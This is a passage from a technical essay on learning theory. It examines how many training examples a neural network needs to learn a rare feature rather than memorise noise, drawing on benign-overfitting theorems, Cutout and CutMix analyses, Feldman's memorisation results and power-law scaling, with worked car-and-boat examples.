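Cao and colleagues prove the higher-power formula for a single feature that every input carries, so $\rho = 1$ and the count is $n$. SNR is the ratio of feature length to noise length. If $n \cdot \text{SNR}^q$ exceeds a logarithmic factor, the network learns the feature, barely memorises the noise, and reaches a small test loss. If $n \cdot \text{SNR}^q$ is smaller than 1 by a logarithmic factor, the network memorises the noise, and its test loss stays at a constant level however small its training loss becomes. The proof requires patches of very high dimension. For $q = 3$, the dimension must be at least of order $n^4$, which is about 17 million for 64 examples, before allowing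 for the number of neurons.

Shen and colleagues prove that a model misses a feature when far fewer than $\sigma^q$ training examples contain it. This condition is the reverse of the higher-power formula.

*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* provides a check for the exponent 2, using a quadratic activation. In its theorem on plain training, $\rho$ is of order $n^{-3/4}$ and the squared noise length is of order $n^{1/2}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and all constants set to 1, the share is 0.1% and the count is 10, as in the running example, but the noise has length 10 instead of 4. The formula then requires 100 examples, so 10 are too few. The theorem also shows that the network fails, with an error of at least $\rho/2.01$, or almost half of the inputs with the rare feature. The network's response to the rare feature stays near its starting level, so even a small amount of a common feature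 elsewhere in the input can cause a wrong prediction.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, study the single-feature model with a small share $p$ of labels flipped. Their network uses ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They prove that a neuron's coefficient for the feature stays about $\text{SNR}^2$ times the sum of its coefficients for the noise vectors. On any one example, the feature therefore contributes about $n \cdot \text{SNR}^2$ times as much to the output as that example's own noise. The near-linear formula gives the point where these two contributions are equal, but the network starts to label new inputs correctly at a different point.

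For that second point, Kou and colleagues prove a different threshold, which for a feature of length 1 depends on how $n$ compares with $\sigma^4/d$. Above the threshold, the test error is within an exponentially small amount of $p$, the lowest possible value. Below it, the error is at least $p + 0.1$. Their conditions require $n \cdot \text{SNR}^2$ to be small, so every network the theorem covers fits its training set mainly through noise, including those with almost no avoidable error. Those networks can still classify new examples well because fresh noise lies almost at right angles to the memorised noise, so even a small response to the feature can determine the sign of the output.

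Shen and colleagues derive a similar cutoff for a rare feature and a simple linear classifier, whose weights are the average of all training patches, each multiplied by its label. The classifier needs more than $\sigma^2\sqrt{n/d}$ examples of the feature, which for $\rho = 1$ reduces to $n > \sigma^4/d$. In the running example, with a million numbers per patch, the cutoff is 1.6 examples. The cutoff rises with $n$ even if the number of examples with the feature stays the same, because every additional training example adds its noise to the average. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* proves that a linear model can recover some features seen only once.

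In a near-linear network, ten photographs are too few for the view from above to outweigh the noise in training, but they are enough for correct labels if there are no misleading traces.

More examples of the minor feature are needed when test inputs also contain a trace of the wrong class's major feature. Suppose this trace has weight $\alpha$ in each test input, and the network fits all training examples by about the same margin. The minor feature supplies a fraction $n\rho/(n\rho + \sigma^2)$ of that margin, and the trace subtracts a fraction $\alpha$, so the network predicts the right label if the first fraction is larger. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 4$, this takes about two examples. With the same $\sigma$, ten examples are enough unless the trace is much stronger, with $\alpha$ at least 0.38.

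### Common, rare and extremely rare features

Oh and Yun combine a near-linear network, misleading traces and three levels of rarity in one model. Each input has at least eight patches. One patch holds a feature that belongs to the input's label. Another, the dominant noise patch, holds strong Gaussian noise plus the faint trace described earlier, which is a copy of a common feature from either label, scaled by $\alpha$. The other patches hold weaker background noise.

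The network has one neuron for each label. Its activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, with slope 1 for clearly positive inputs and a smaller slope $\beta$ for negative ones. Let $D$ be the length of the dominant noise and $B$ the length of the noise in one background patch (in the paper's notation, $D^2 = \sigma_d^2 d$ and $B^2 = \sigma_b^2 d$). The frequency conditions and results follow, where $\ll$ means "smaller by a growing factor".

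| Features | Condition | Plain training | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | $\rho$ constant, $D^2/\beta \ll n$ | learns | learns | learns |
| Rare | $B^2/\beta \ll n\rho \ll \alpha^2 D^2$ | guesses | learns | learns |
| Extremely rare | $n\rho \ll \alpha^2 B^2$ | guesses | guesses | learns |

The upper limits on $n\rho$ also include a logarithmic safety margin. Every feature, even an extremely rare one, must have a count far above $\sqrt{n}\log d$.

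If $R$ is the total share of the rare features and $E$ that of the extremely rare ones, the test accuracies are

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(R + E), \qquad 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}E, \qquad 1,$$

for plain training, Cutout and CutMix respectively, up to errors that vanish faster than any power of $1/d$. With $R = 15\%$ and $E = 5\%$, they are 90%, 97.5% and nearly 100%. On an OOD test set with 10% common, 45% rare and 45% extremely rare features, the same guessing would give 55%, 77.5% and nearly 100%.

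All three methods classify the original training set perfectly, so training accuracy can't distinguish them. For plain training and Cutout, the results hold from some iteration onwards, up to any polynomial number of iterations. These results cover more of training than the theorem of Shen and colleagues, which applies only until the network fits its data. For CutMix, Oh and Yun prove that a good network appears at some iteration within the same span.

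Plain training fails on the rare features because the network memorises the dominant noise first. On a new input with a rare feature, the network responds more strongly to the confusing feature than to the rare one, and the confusing feature points to the right label only half the time. By the estimate above, this failure requires $n\rho/D^2$ to be below about $\alpha$. The proof makes the stricter assumption that $n\rho/D^2$ is below $\alpha^2$.

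These conditions describe the limit as $d$ grows without bound, which is far from practical sizes. Oh and Yun give one set of suitable values as powers of $d$. For patches of a million numbers ($d = 10^6$), these values give about 250 training examples, with a "rare" feature in 25% of them and an "extremely rare" one in 7%. The rare feature therefore appears in about 63 examples, which is about twice $B^2 \approx 32$ and half of $\alpha^2D^2 \approx 126$. With the same powers, the number of examples containing the extremely rare feature exceeds $\sqrt{n}\log d$ only when $d$ is above about $10^{630}$.

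### Why Cutout lowers the threshold

Cutout blanks out a random part of each training image and keeps the label. In the patch model, it removes $C$ of the $P$ patches, with $C$ less than half of $P$, and training averages the loss over all such choices. Some altered copies lose the dominant noise patch but keep the feature. With $P = 8$ and $C = 2$, 3 in 14 copies do.

The network cannot fit these copies through the dominant noise, even if it has already memorised that noise. They continue to affect the weights until the network fits them through the feature or through background noise. The relevant noise length is therefore $B$ instead of $D$, which lowers the threshold from the order of $D^2$ to the order of $B^2$. Cutout can't lower it further, because there are too many background patches to remove them all at once. The network learns an extremely rare feature more slowly than the background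 noise, so it memorises the background.

We can illustrate the size of the effect by adding a third patch to the running example, with background noise of length 2. In the copies without the dominant noise, the threshold is about 4 examples for a near-linear network and 8 for a cubic one, so ten photographs would be enough for both. If the background noise had length 3, the thresholds would be 9 and 27, and ten photographs would be too few for the cubic network.

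Cutout also removes the feature from some copies, and the network can fit those copies only by using noise. Oh and Yun note that in real images, where features and noise may each cover several patches, a larger cut removes more noise but also more of the evidence for the label.

### Why CutMix works differently

CutMix pastes patches from one image into another and mixes their labels in the same proportion. If three of eight patches come from a car and five from a boat, the label is three-eighths car and five-eighths boat. In the version Oh and Yun analyse, the number of pasted patches is equally likely to be any whole number from zero to $P$.

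With mixed labels, a network that recognises a training photograph by one memorised noise patch no longer fits the data well. Moving that patch into another image changes the output completely but changes the label by only one-eighth. Moving any other patch also changes the label by one-eighth but leaves the output unchanged. Since the output is a sum over patches, the network can match the mixed labels best by giving every patch of a car photograph the same weight in favour of "car".

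Oh and Yun prove that this happens at the minimum of the CutMix loss. The loss is convex in the contributions that individual features and noise patches make to the output, which lets them describe the minimum exactly. At the minimum, every patch of every training example with a given label contributes the same amount, whether it holds a common feature, an extremely rare one or noise. The loss is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck, but they show that it gets close to this minimum.

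At the minimum of the CutMix loss, a rare feature has as much influence as a common one. On a new input, the rare feature contributes far more than the confusing feature, which is weaker by a factor of about $\alpha$, and the fresh noise contributes almost nothing. With plain training or Cutout, the network learns a feature only if it does so before memorising the noise that remains. CutMix removes this condition because memorising one patch is not enough to fit the mixed images. With CutMix, the network also memorises all of the noise. This is harmless in the model, where noise never recurs, but Oh and Yun warn that it could reduce accuracy on real images.

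Even with CutMix, the proof requires each feature to appear in far more than $\sqrt{n}\log d$ training examples, so it gives no guarantee for a feature that appears in only ten photographs out of 10,000.

### Experiments with the three methods

Oh and Yun's simulation used 300 examples with three patches each. Common features appeared in 80% of the examples, rare features in 15% and extremely rare features in 5%. Each label has its own features, so a single common feature vector appeared in about 120 examples, a rare one in about 22 and an extremely rare one in about 8. The squared length of the noise was 125 in the dominant patch and 45 in the background patch.

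Plain training learned the common features, Cutout also learned the rare ones, and CutMix learned all three kinds almost equally. This order matches the prediction, but the near-linear formula is off by a factor of about two for Cutout, which learned a feature from 22 examples when the formula gives a minimum of 45. The formula leaves out constant factors of this size. The results were similar with ten neurons per label, and with a smoothed ReLU instead of a leaky one. The plots show how strongly the network responds to each feature, not its accuracy on inputs with that feature. In a near-linear network, a weak response can still give the right label.

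Oh and Yun also trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. With only random crops and flips, test accuracy was 95.16%. Adding Cutout raised it to 96.05%, and adding CutMix instead raised it to 96.29%. To look for rare features, they repeated the training on a tenth of the training images and examined the errors on the other nine-tenths. Real images have no feature counts, so they used the C-score, a published measure of how regular an image is within its class. Images with low scores are unusual and hard to classify.

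| Method | Mean C-score of misclassified images | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training (with crops and flips) | 0.687 | 0.615 |
| Cutout | 0.679 | 0.599 |
| CutMix | 0.670 | 0.575 |

The images that networks still misclassify with Cutout and CutMix are slightly more unusual. The images that only the augmented networks got right include frogs of unusual colours. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because any improvement that corrects the easier errors first leaves more unusual errors behind, whether or not the network has learned a rare feature.

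Another test supports the account of CutMix more directly. Oh and Yun made 500,000 mixtures of cat and dog images at each of several mixing ratios and recorded the difference between the network's dog and cat outputs. The network trained with CutMix produced fewer extreme differences, as one would expect if it used all parts of an image more evenly.

### How sharp is the threshold?

The published bounds differ in how precisely they locate the threshold. Kou and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, which determine the threshold for test error up to a constant factor. The two theorems by Cao and colleagues match only up to logarithmic factors, leaving what they describe as a slim band in which the test loss is "not well characterized". *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* proves failure for one choice of powers and does not locate the threshold.

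The gap is widest in the theorems of Oh and Yun. Plain training provably fails when the number of examples is far below $\alpha^2D^2$, and their condition for learning is a number far above $D^2/\beta$. These limits differ by a factor of $1/(\alpha^2\beta)$, or 1,000 if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. For noise of length $D = 4$, the limits would then be 0.16 and 160 examples, even without the logarithms. Ten examples fall between these limits, so the theorems don't establish whether ten are enough.

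We can use the growth equations to estimate what happens in between. The next table shows how much of the output on a training photograph from above comes from the minor feature, using the starting values of the running example. For the cubic network, it gives the share when the noise alignment reaches 1.

| Count $n\rho$ | Near-linear network | Cubic network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | below 0.001% |
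| 16 | 50% | below 0.001% |
| 32 | 67% | below 0.001% |
| 60 | 79% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 80% | 1.5% |
| 66 | 80% | 50% |

In the near-linear network, each additional example increases the feature's share a little, with no abrupt change at 16. The cubic network changes over within a few examples. Slightly before that change, at a count of about 50, it begins to label new photographs correctly. At that count, its alignment with the feature reaches 0.04, about the size of its response to fresh noise.

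The cubic threshold depends on details the formula omits. If training continues until the output on these photographs reaches 5, about 56 examples are enough for the feature alignment to reach 1. If it continues until the output reaches 10, about 48 are enough. The starting weights matter more. A neuron whose initial response to the feature is 0.02 instead of 0.01 needs only about 33 examples, while an unusually strong initial response to the noise raises the number.

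## Can one or two examples ever suffice?

In some results, a model can classify new inputs correctly after seeing just one example of a rare feature. In others, it can't reach good accuracy unless it memorises such examples. These results don't contradict the thresholds of 16 and 64 examples, because they rest on different assumptions about the noise in each example and about what else a test input contains.

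### The case for memorising rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photos of a bird species from different angles. Their frequencies are long-tailed, with a few common subpopulations and very many rare ones that together make up a large share of the data. A training set from such a distribution contains many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation. Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and fitting these improves accuracy noticeably. Others are outliers from subpopulations so rare that fitting them is useless. An algorithm can't distinguish the two kinds from one example, so it has to fit both.

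The theorem puts a price on not doing so:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons the model gets wrong}).$$

Here $\tau_1$ is roughly the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman gives an example with $n = 50{,}000$ training examples and 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With two classes, an algorithm that does no better than guessing on singletons has an error 4 percentage points above the optimum of 8.5%. This excess error is negligible if no subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$. All these errors are in-distribution, so the excess could be much larger on a test set weighted towards the tail.

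The theorem shows that fitting rare examples is necessary, but not that it is enough. Feldman defines a model as having memorised an example's label if it predicts that label after training with the example but probably wouldn't after training without it. A model could meet this definition by using either the feature or the noise. The cubic network in the running example has partly memorised the labels of its ten photographs taken from above, but it still guesses on new ones.

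Feldman extends the theorem to subpopulations with many different members by assuming coupling, which means that the model's prediction on a training example resembles its predictions on new members of the same subpopulation. Noise memorisation breaks this link. For linear classifiers that separate the training data by a wide margin, Feldman proves that one example is enough for strong coupling if subpopulations are nearly independent of each other. In his illustration, each subpopulation has a centre of length 1, and its members lie within a distance of 1 from it. The noise is therefore at most as long as the feature, whereas in the running example it is four times as long. With noise that long, the theorem's conditions would require patches of about 500 trillion numbers by a rough estimate, though a direct calculation below shows that a million are enough.

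### Single examples in real image data

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for individual training images that affect predictions on particular test images. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the networks whose subset included a given image with those whose subset did not. They used subsets because retraining a network without each image in turn would have taken far too long.

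About 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3, meaning that including the image in training raised the model's chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size. There were also 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended this strongly on just one training image.

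So one training example can make a difference in a deep network, at least for about 2.6% of ImageNet's test images. In most pairs, the training and test images visibly resembled each other, so much of what was peculiar to the training image may have recurred in the test image instead of being replaced by fresh noise. The search also can't measure how often a network saw a rare feature once and learned nothing from it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results on the need for memorisation apply to typical datasets.

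### Features without noise patches

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* goes further than Feldman by testing new combinations of rare features. Its inputs have $d$ coordinates, each of which is a feature. Feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, in which case its value is $+1$ or $-1$, and absent otherwise, with value 0. The model has to predict a number, which is a weighted sum of the features plus random label noise with standard deviation $\sigma_y$. (The paper writes $\sigma$, but here $\sigma$ already means the length of the noise patch.)

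There are more features than examples, so many sets of weights fit the data equally well. The paper studies the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector among those with the lowest training error. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches this solution if all weights start at zero.

Without label noise, the training set works like a system of equations. Many examples contain only common features, and these determine the common features' weights exactly. Most of the other examples contain just one rare feature, whose weight is then the only unknown. If the common features of an example contribute 1.2 to a target value of 2.0, the rare feature must contribute 0.8, so one example is enough to determine its weight. One example is not enough when it contains two features that each occur nowhere else in the training set. It determines only their combined contribution, which the minimum-norm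 solution splits equally between them.

With label noise, the error in that one label goes straight into the weight of the rare feature. If a test input combines $t$ features that each appeared once, the errors add up, and the informal version of the theorem bounds the expected squared error by

$$\sigma_y^2\, t .$$

For two features and $\sigma_y = 0.05$, this is 0.005, or a typical error of about 0.07. The formal theorem in the paper's corrected version adds a factor of $\ln d$ and terms for the common features and for those never seen in training. A rare feature's contribution shrinks in proportion to the number of examples that contain it. With label noise, the result also requires frequencies to fall faster than $1/i^2$, rather than just faster than $1/i$, so that rare features seldom share an example.

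A simulation used 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, with about five features per example. For most rates of decay in feature frequency, the error on rare features was roughly proportional to the label noise, as predicted. The error rose when the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fell only as $1/i$. Rare features then appeared often enough to interfere with each other, but too rarely for the errors to average out.

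The inputs in this model have no noise patch, so when a rare feature appears in only one example, that example contains nothing else to memorise except features whose weights can be worked out from other examples. The result therefore doesn't contradict a threshold caused by competition between a feature and noise.

### Adding up digits

The same paper tests the idea on neural networks that add up three handwritten digits, each given as a separate image. Low digits were common in the training set, where 0 appeared 77,435 times and 8 only 955 times. The number of 9s varied between runs. Every test input contained at least one 9, from images that the network had not seen. Three network designs did well. They applied the same kind of image network to each digit separately, then combined the results by simple addition or with one or two trained layers. A fourth design, which treated the three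 images like the colour channels of a single picture and mixed them from the first layer, did much worse.

To test even rarer inputs, the training set included ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Each character appeared exactly once and had an arbitrary value from 0 to 9. Each test input contained two of these characters. The next table shows the test loss with and without strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that kept the networks from fully fitting the training set.

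| Design | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, simple sum | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, one combining layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate images, two combining layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images mixed from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The networks that could both memorise a character and process it separately used it correctly in a new combination. Without weight decay, the mixed design had a training loss of only 0.0023, so it had also fitted the data, but its fit depended on the other two images.

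However, the test inputs reused the same character images as training, so a network that had memorised only the peculiarities of each image would have passed. The experiment shows that networks can recombine memorised pieces, but not that they can recognise a second drawing of a character after seeing one, which is what a new photograph from above requires.

### When the noise itself is informative

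Memorising noise can help a model classify new inputs if the noise differs between classes. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, each class $k$ has its own matrix $A_k$, which sets the directions in which that class's noise is strong. For instance, car photographs might vary mostly in paint and reflections, and boat photographs in waves and rigging.

The noise still averages zero, so a new patch is as likely to point away from a memorised one as towards it, and a linear classifier gains nothing on average. A ReLU network can gain, because it blocks negative responses. The neurons for "car" have absorbed noise from many cars, so a new car's noise tends to produce larger responses in them than in the neurons for "boat". The theorem measures this advantage of class $k$ over class $j$ by the noise correlation ratio

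$$\Gamma_{k,j} = \frac{n_k\,\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F^2}{n_j\,\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$ and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. When the ratio is large, the error on what the paper calls long-tailed inputs is exponentially small. When both this ratio and the signal-to-noise ratio are small, the error stays above a constant, as in the earlier theory. Cars and boats in the running example have the same kind of noise and are about equally frequent, so the ratio is 1 and the noise gives no help.

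The ratio depends on the classes' relative sizes, not their absolute sizes, so in simulations with almost no feature, accuracy stayed about the same when each class had anywhere from 10 to 200 examples. With 100 examples per class and a high ratio, accuracy was nearly perfect even when the feature's strength was close to zero.

This is a narrow exception to the rule that memorised noise is useless. The paper defines long-tailed inputs as those whose noise strongly activates the trained network's neurons for the correct class, so the theorem's guarantee covers cases in which the noise already favours the right answer. The information also comes from the class as a whole. In the running example, about 5,000 photographs of cars from the side could supply it, but it would help with photographs from above only if they had the same kind of noise. In this respect, class-specific noise is more like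 a common feature than a rare one learned from a single example.

On real images, the paper reports high ratios between the classes of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. It also ranks images by how much each adds to the variation within its class. Removing the highest-ranked images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. The highest-ranked images were atypical, such as scrawled digits, and may have helped accuracy because they contained rare features rather than informative noise.

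### One photograph in the running example

We can calculate directly what one photograph from above is worth to a linear classifier. Suppose that $m$ training photographs show this view, and that their noise vectors are at right angles to each other and to the features. The minimum-norm classifier gives the minor feature some weight $a$ and gives each of these noise vectors a weight $b$, with the sign of its label. The noise has a squared length of 16, so every photograph gets the right score if

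$$a + 16b = 1 .$$

These weights add $a^2 + 16mb^2$ to the squared length of the weight vector. Making this as small as possible gives

$$a = \frac{m}{m+16}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{m+16}.$$

The feature's share of the score is the same as in the near-linear network, where it was 38% with ten photographs. With one photograph, it is 1/17, or about 6%, and the other 94% comes from noise that will never recur.

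Yet 6% is enough if nothing outweighs it. The feature contributes about 0.059 to the score of a new photograph from above, with the right sign. With a million numbers per patch, the photograph's noise changes the score by only about 0.001. A single training photograph would reduce the error on the running example's OOD test set from 45% to almost zero.

The averaging classifier needed more than 1.6 examples because it weights the noise of all 10,000 photographs equally. The minimum-norm classifier fits the side views almost entirely through their shared feature, so it weights each of their noise vectors by only about 1/10,000.

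Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, explain more generally how such a small weight can be enough. They call the fraction of the true weight that remains after training its survival, $\mathrm{SU}$, and the typical size of the random disturbance on a new input its contamination, $\mathrm{CN}$. For a linear model with Gaussian features, the errors are

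$$\text{squared error} = (1-\mathrm{SU})^2 + \mathrm{CN}^2, \qquad \text{classification error} = \frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\mathrm{SU}}{\mathrm{CN}} .$$

A low squared error requires survival close to 1, but accurate classification only requires survival to be much larger than contamination. With the survival of 0.059 and contamination of 0.001 above, the squared error is 0.89, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The classification error is only about 0.5%, and it occurs because a Gaussian feature is sometimes very faint. In the running example, the feature always has length 1, so the classification error is practically zero.

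The result also applies to the logistic loss. Gradient descent on this loss approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the training examples as far as possible from the boundary. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, this classifier is very likely to coincide with the minimum-norm one when the input dimension $d$ and the number of examples $n$ satisfy $d > 10n\ln n + n - 1$. With 10,000 examples, each input must contain more than about 931,000 numbers. In the idealised running example, the two classifiers coincide exactly. A cubic network, by contrast, would memorise the single photograph and still guess on new ones.

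### Competing features in the test input

As in the near-linear network, a faint trace of the wrong class's major feature raises the number of examples needed. On a new car seen from above, the trace might be a reflection that looks like a waterline. A trace of strength 0.2 subtracts about 0.2 from the score for the correct label, so $m$ must exceed 4. With only one photograph from above in the training set, the score is $-0.14$, and the classifier gets nearly every such input wrong. If all the minor-feature inputs in the OOD test set contained this trace, the error would be 90%, the same as with no training photographs from above.

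One photograph is enough if the contrary major feature is present only as a trace, with a strength of up to about 0.06. At full strength, that feature determines the classification unless the minor feature is at least as common in training. If the training photographs from above contain the same trace, four are enough instead of five, because the classifier has to compensate for the trace to fit them.

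Rare features can also combine in classification, as they do in the linear model, so several together can outweigh a competitor. If a test input contained four minor features that each appeared in one training photograph, they would together contribute $4/17$, or 0.24, which is more than the competitor's 0.2.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, observed the effect of a strong competing feature in a simulation. Each of 3,000 examples had a noisy core feature that always indicated the label and a much clearer spurious feature that agreed with the label in 90% of cases. Training gave the minority, where the two disagreed, as much total weight as the majority. Very large models still used the spurious feature and memorised the minority examples, and their error on the worst-affected group was about 55%.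 A smaller model that could not memorise everything had an error of 28.5% on its worst-affected group. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise centred on zero, a large model did best.

The core feature was the same in both versions, so whether a large model used it well depended on the feature competing with it. Unlike in the running example, the competing feature in the simulation was present during training and affected which solution the model found. In the calculation above, the competing feature can cause failure even if it first appears alongside the minor feature at test time.

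### When one example is enough

A single example is most likely to suffice when it contains little noise. For noise of length $\sigma$, the minimum-norm weight of a feature seen once is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ instead of 4, the weight rises from 0.06 to 0.8, and only a strong competing feature could outweigh it. The kind of network also matters less, because the higher-power threshold $\sigma^3$ falls from 64 to 0.125 and even a cubic network learns the feature before the noise. The sparse linear model is the extreme case, with $\sigma = 0$ and a weight of 1.

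With noise as strong as in the running example, one photograph is enough only if training behaves almost linearly and test inputs contain almost nothing that points to the wrong class. The features must also be nearly orthogonal, because an overlap between them can itself point to the wrong class. If the view of a car from above had an inner product of $-0.2$ with the side view, every photograph from above would look slightly like a boat to the classifier, which would again need four examples.

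A helpful overlap has the opposite effect and can make one example enough, even when a rare input looks nothing like the training example of its kind. *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) shows this with artificial sentences. Each word belongs to a hidden concept, such as dairy, vegetable or meat, and a sentence's category depends on its sequence of concepts. A network might see "cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek" once and later have to classify "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce", which has the same sequence of concepts but a different word in every position.

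Their experiment had 1,000 categories, each with five training sentences from a common sequence and one from a rare sequence. The network classified 99.8% of new sentences from the rare sequences correctly. It had learned from the common sentences which words are interchangeable, so its later layers would represent the two sentences above in nearly the same way, in effect removing most of the noise from the rare example. Methods that relied on features fixed in advance couldn't do this. Laurent and colleagues prove that a classifier that looks for the most similar training sentence, using any fixed features, succeeds at most 1.6% of the time on average over all possible tasks of this kind. With five rare examples per category instead of one, the best fixed-feature method they tested still reached only 4.2%.

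## What happens as the number of rare features grows?

The running example has a single minor feature. Suppose instead that the unusual photographs come from ten viewpoints, each with its own feature, and that together they still make up 0.1% of the training set. Each feature then appears in 0.01% of the photographs, or about one in a set of 10,000.

In general, if $K$ minor features split a total share $\mu$ equally, each has the share $\rho = \mu/K$ and the minor-feature count $n\mu/K$. If plain training needs $T$ examples to learn a feature, the training set must satisfy

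$$n \gtrsim \frac{KT}{\mu}.$$

The competition with noise determines $T$, which was 16 for the near-linear network and 64 for the cubic one.

| $K$ | Share of each feature | Chance that 10,000 photographs never show a given feature | $n$ for $T = 16$ | $n$ for $T = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 37% | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 90% | 1.6 million | 6.4 million |

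The number of photographs needed rises with the number of rare features because the features share a fixed 0.1% of the data. If each of the ten viewpoints had its own 0.1%, 64,000 photographs would still be roughly enough for the cubic network. The features are at right angles to each other, so how long each takes to learn depends on its own frequency, not on the number of other features.

The number of minor features has no effect on the network's test error as long as it has learned none of them. The error is 0.05% in distribution and 45% on the OOD test set, whether the rare photographs show one viewpoint or a hundred. Neither figure shows how much more data the network would need.

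### Features that never appear

The third column of the table is $(1-\rho)^n$, the chance that a feature with share $\rho$ is absent from all $n$ examples. With ten viewpoints, a set of 10,000 photographs lacks three or four of them on average. Even the minimum-norm linear classifier, which can learn a feature from one example, then has an error of about 17% on the OOD test set, because its predictions are no better than chance on the missing viewpoints.

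Seeing every feature takes more data than seeing most of them. The expected number of missing features is about $Ke^{-n\mu/K}$, and bringing it down to a small value $\delta$ requires

$$n \approx \frac{K}{\mu}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the average count per feature must be 3.0 if $K = 1$, 5.3 if $K = 10$ and 9.9 if $K = 1{,}000$. The logarithm matters less when each feature needs many examples. If 64 is a sharp threshold, a 95% chance that every feature reaches it requires an average count of about 78 if $K = 1$, 86 if $K = 10$ and 100 if $K = 1{,}000$. Ten viewpoints then need about 860,000 photographs, instead of the 640,000 that would give an average of 64 each.

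Equally rare features also reach the threshold at about the same training-set size. With ten viewpoints and $T = 64$, the expected share of features above the threshold rises from 3% at 500,000 photographs to 97% at 800,000. The OOD error would stay near 45% over a wide range of training-set sizes and then drop quickly. When the features differ in frequency, the error falls much more gradually.

### Power-law frequencies

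In Feldman's calculation, frequencies followed Zipf's law. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, allow frequency and importance to fall at different rates. In the notation used here, the $r$-th most common feature has the frequency $\rho_r$ and adds an amount $c_r$ to the error until the model learns it:

$$\rho_r = \frac{r^{-\zeta}}{Z}, \qquad c_r \propto r^{-\beta}.$$

Both exponents are above 1, and $Z$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the slope of the leaky ReLU.) Features are now ranked from common to rare instead of being sharply divided into major and minor.

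The derivation has three steps, if one example is enough to learn a feature:

1. The chance of never seeing feature $r$ is about $e^{-n\rho_r}$. It changes from small to large around the rank where the expected count $n\rho_r$ is 1, which is $r^* = (n/Z)^{1/\zeta}$.
2. The features beyond that rank contribute an error proportional to $\int_{r^*}^{\infty} r^{-\beta}\,dr = (r^*)^{-(\beta-1)}/(\beta-1)$.
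3. Substituting for $r^*$ gives

$$\text{error} \propto n^{-(\beta-1)/\zeta}.$$

Zhao and Ren also treat the features near the boundary exactly, which changes the constant but leaves the exponent the same.

If the model guesses whenever an unlearned feature appears, missing feature $r$ adds half of that feature's test frequency to the error. In-distribution test data have the same feature frequencies as the training set, so $\beta = \zeta$ and the exponent is $1 - 1/\zeta$. $\beta$ is smaller for a test set in which rare features appear more often. With $\zeta = 2$, lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 1.2 cuts the exponent from 0.5 to 0.1. Halving the error then takes $2^{1/0.1} = 1{,}024$ times as much data, instead of $2^{1/0.5} = 4$ times.

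| Training examples | In-distribution error ($\beta = 2$) | OOD error ($\beta = 1.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.35% | 17.8% |
| 40,000 | 0.17% | 15.5% |
| 10.24 million | 0.011% | 8.9% |

In-distribution results can therefore be very misleading about how quickly more data will reduce the OOD error. The same change in the training data can even improve the in-distribution exponent and worsen the OOD one. If $\zeta$ rises from 2 to 3, which makes rare features even rarer, the in-distribution exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while the OOD exponent, with $\beta$ still at 1.2, falls from 0.1 to 0.067.

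The formula breaks down if $\beta$ is 1 or less, because the total importance of infinitely many features would then be infinite. A test set that gives every feature equal weight has $\beta = 0$, so it only makes sense with a finite number $K$ of features. For the rarest of them to have an expected count of $T$, the training set needs

$$n = ZTK^{\zeta}.$$

With 1,000 features, $\zeta = 2$ and $T = 1$, this is about 1.6 million examples. If the same features were equally common and together made up the whole training set, an average count of 1 would take only 1,000 examples. The number of examples grows in proportion to $K$ when frequencies are equal, but as $K^{\zeta}$ when they follow a power law. With finitely many features, the error in Zhao and Ren eventually stops following a power law and falls exponentially, once every feature is likely to have appeared.

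### When one example is not enough

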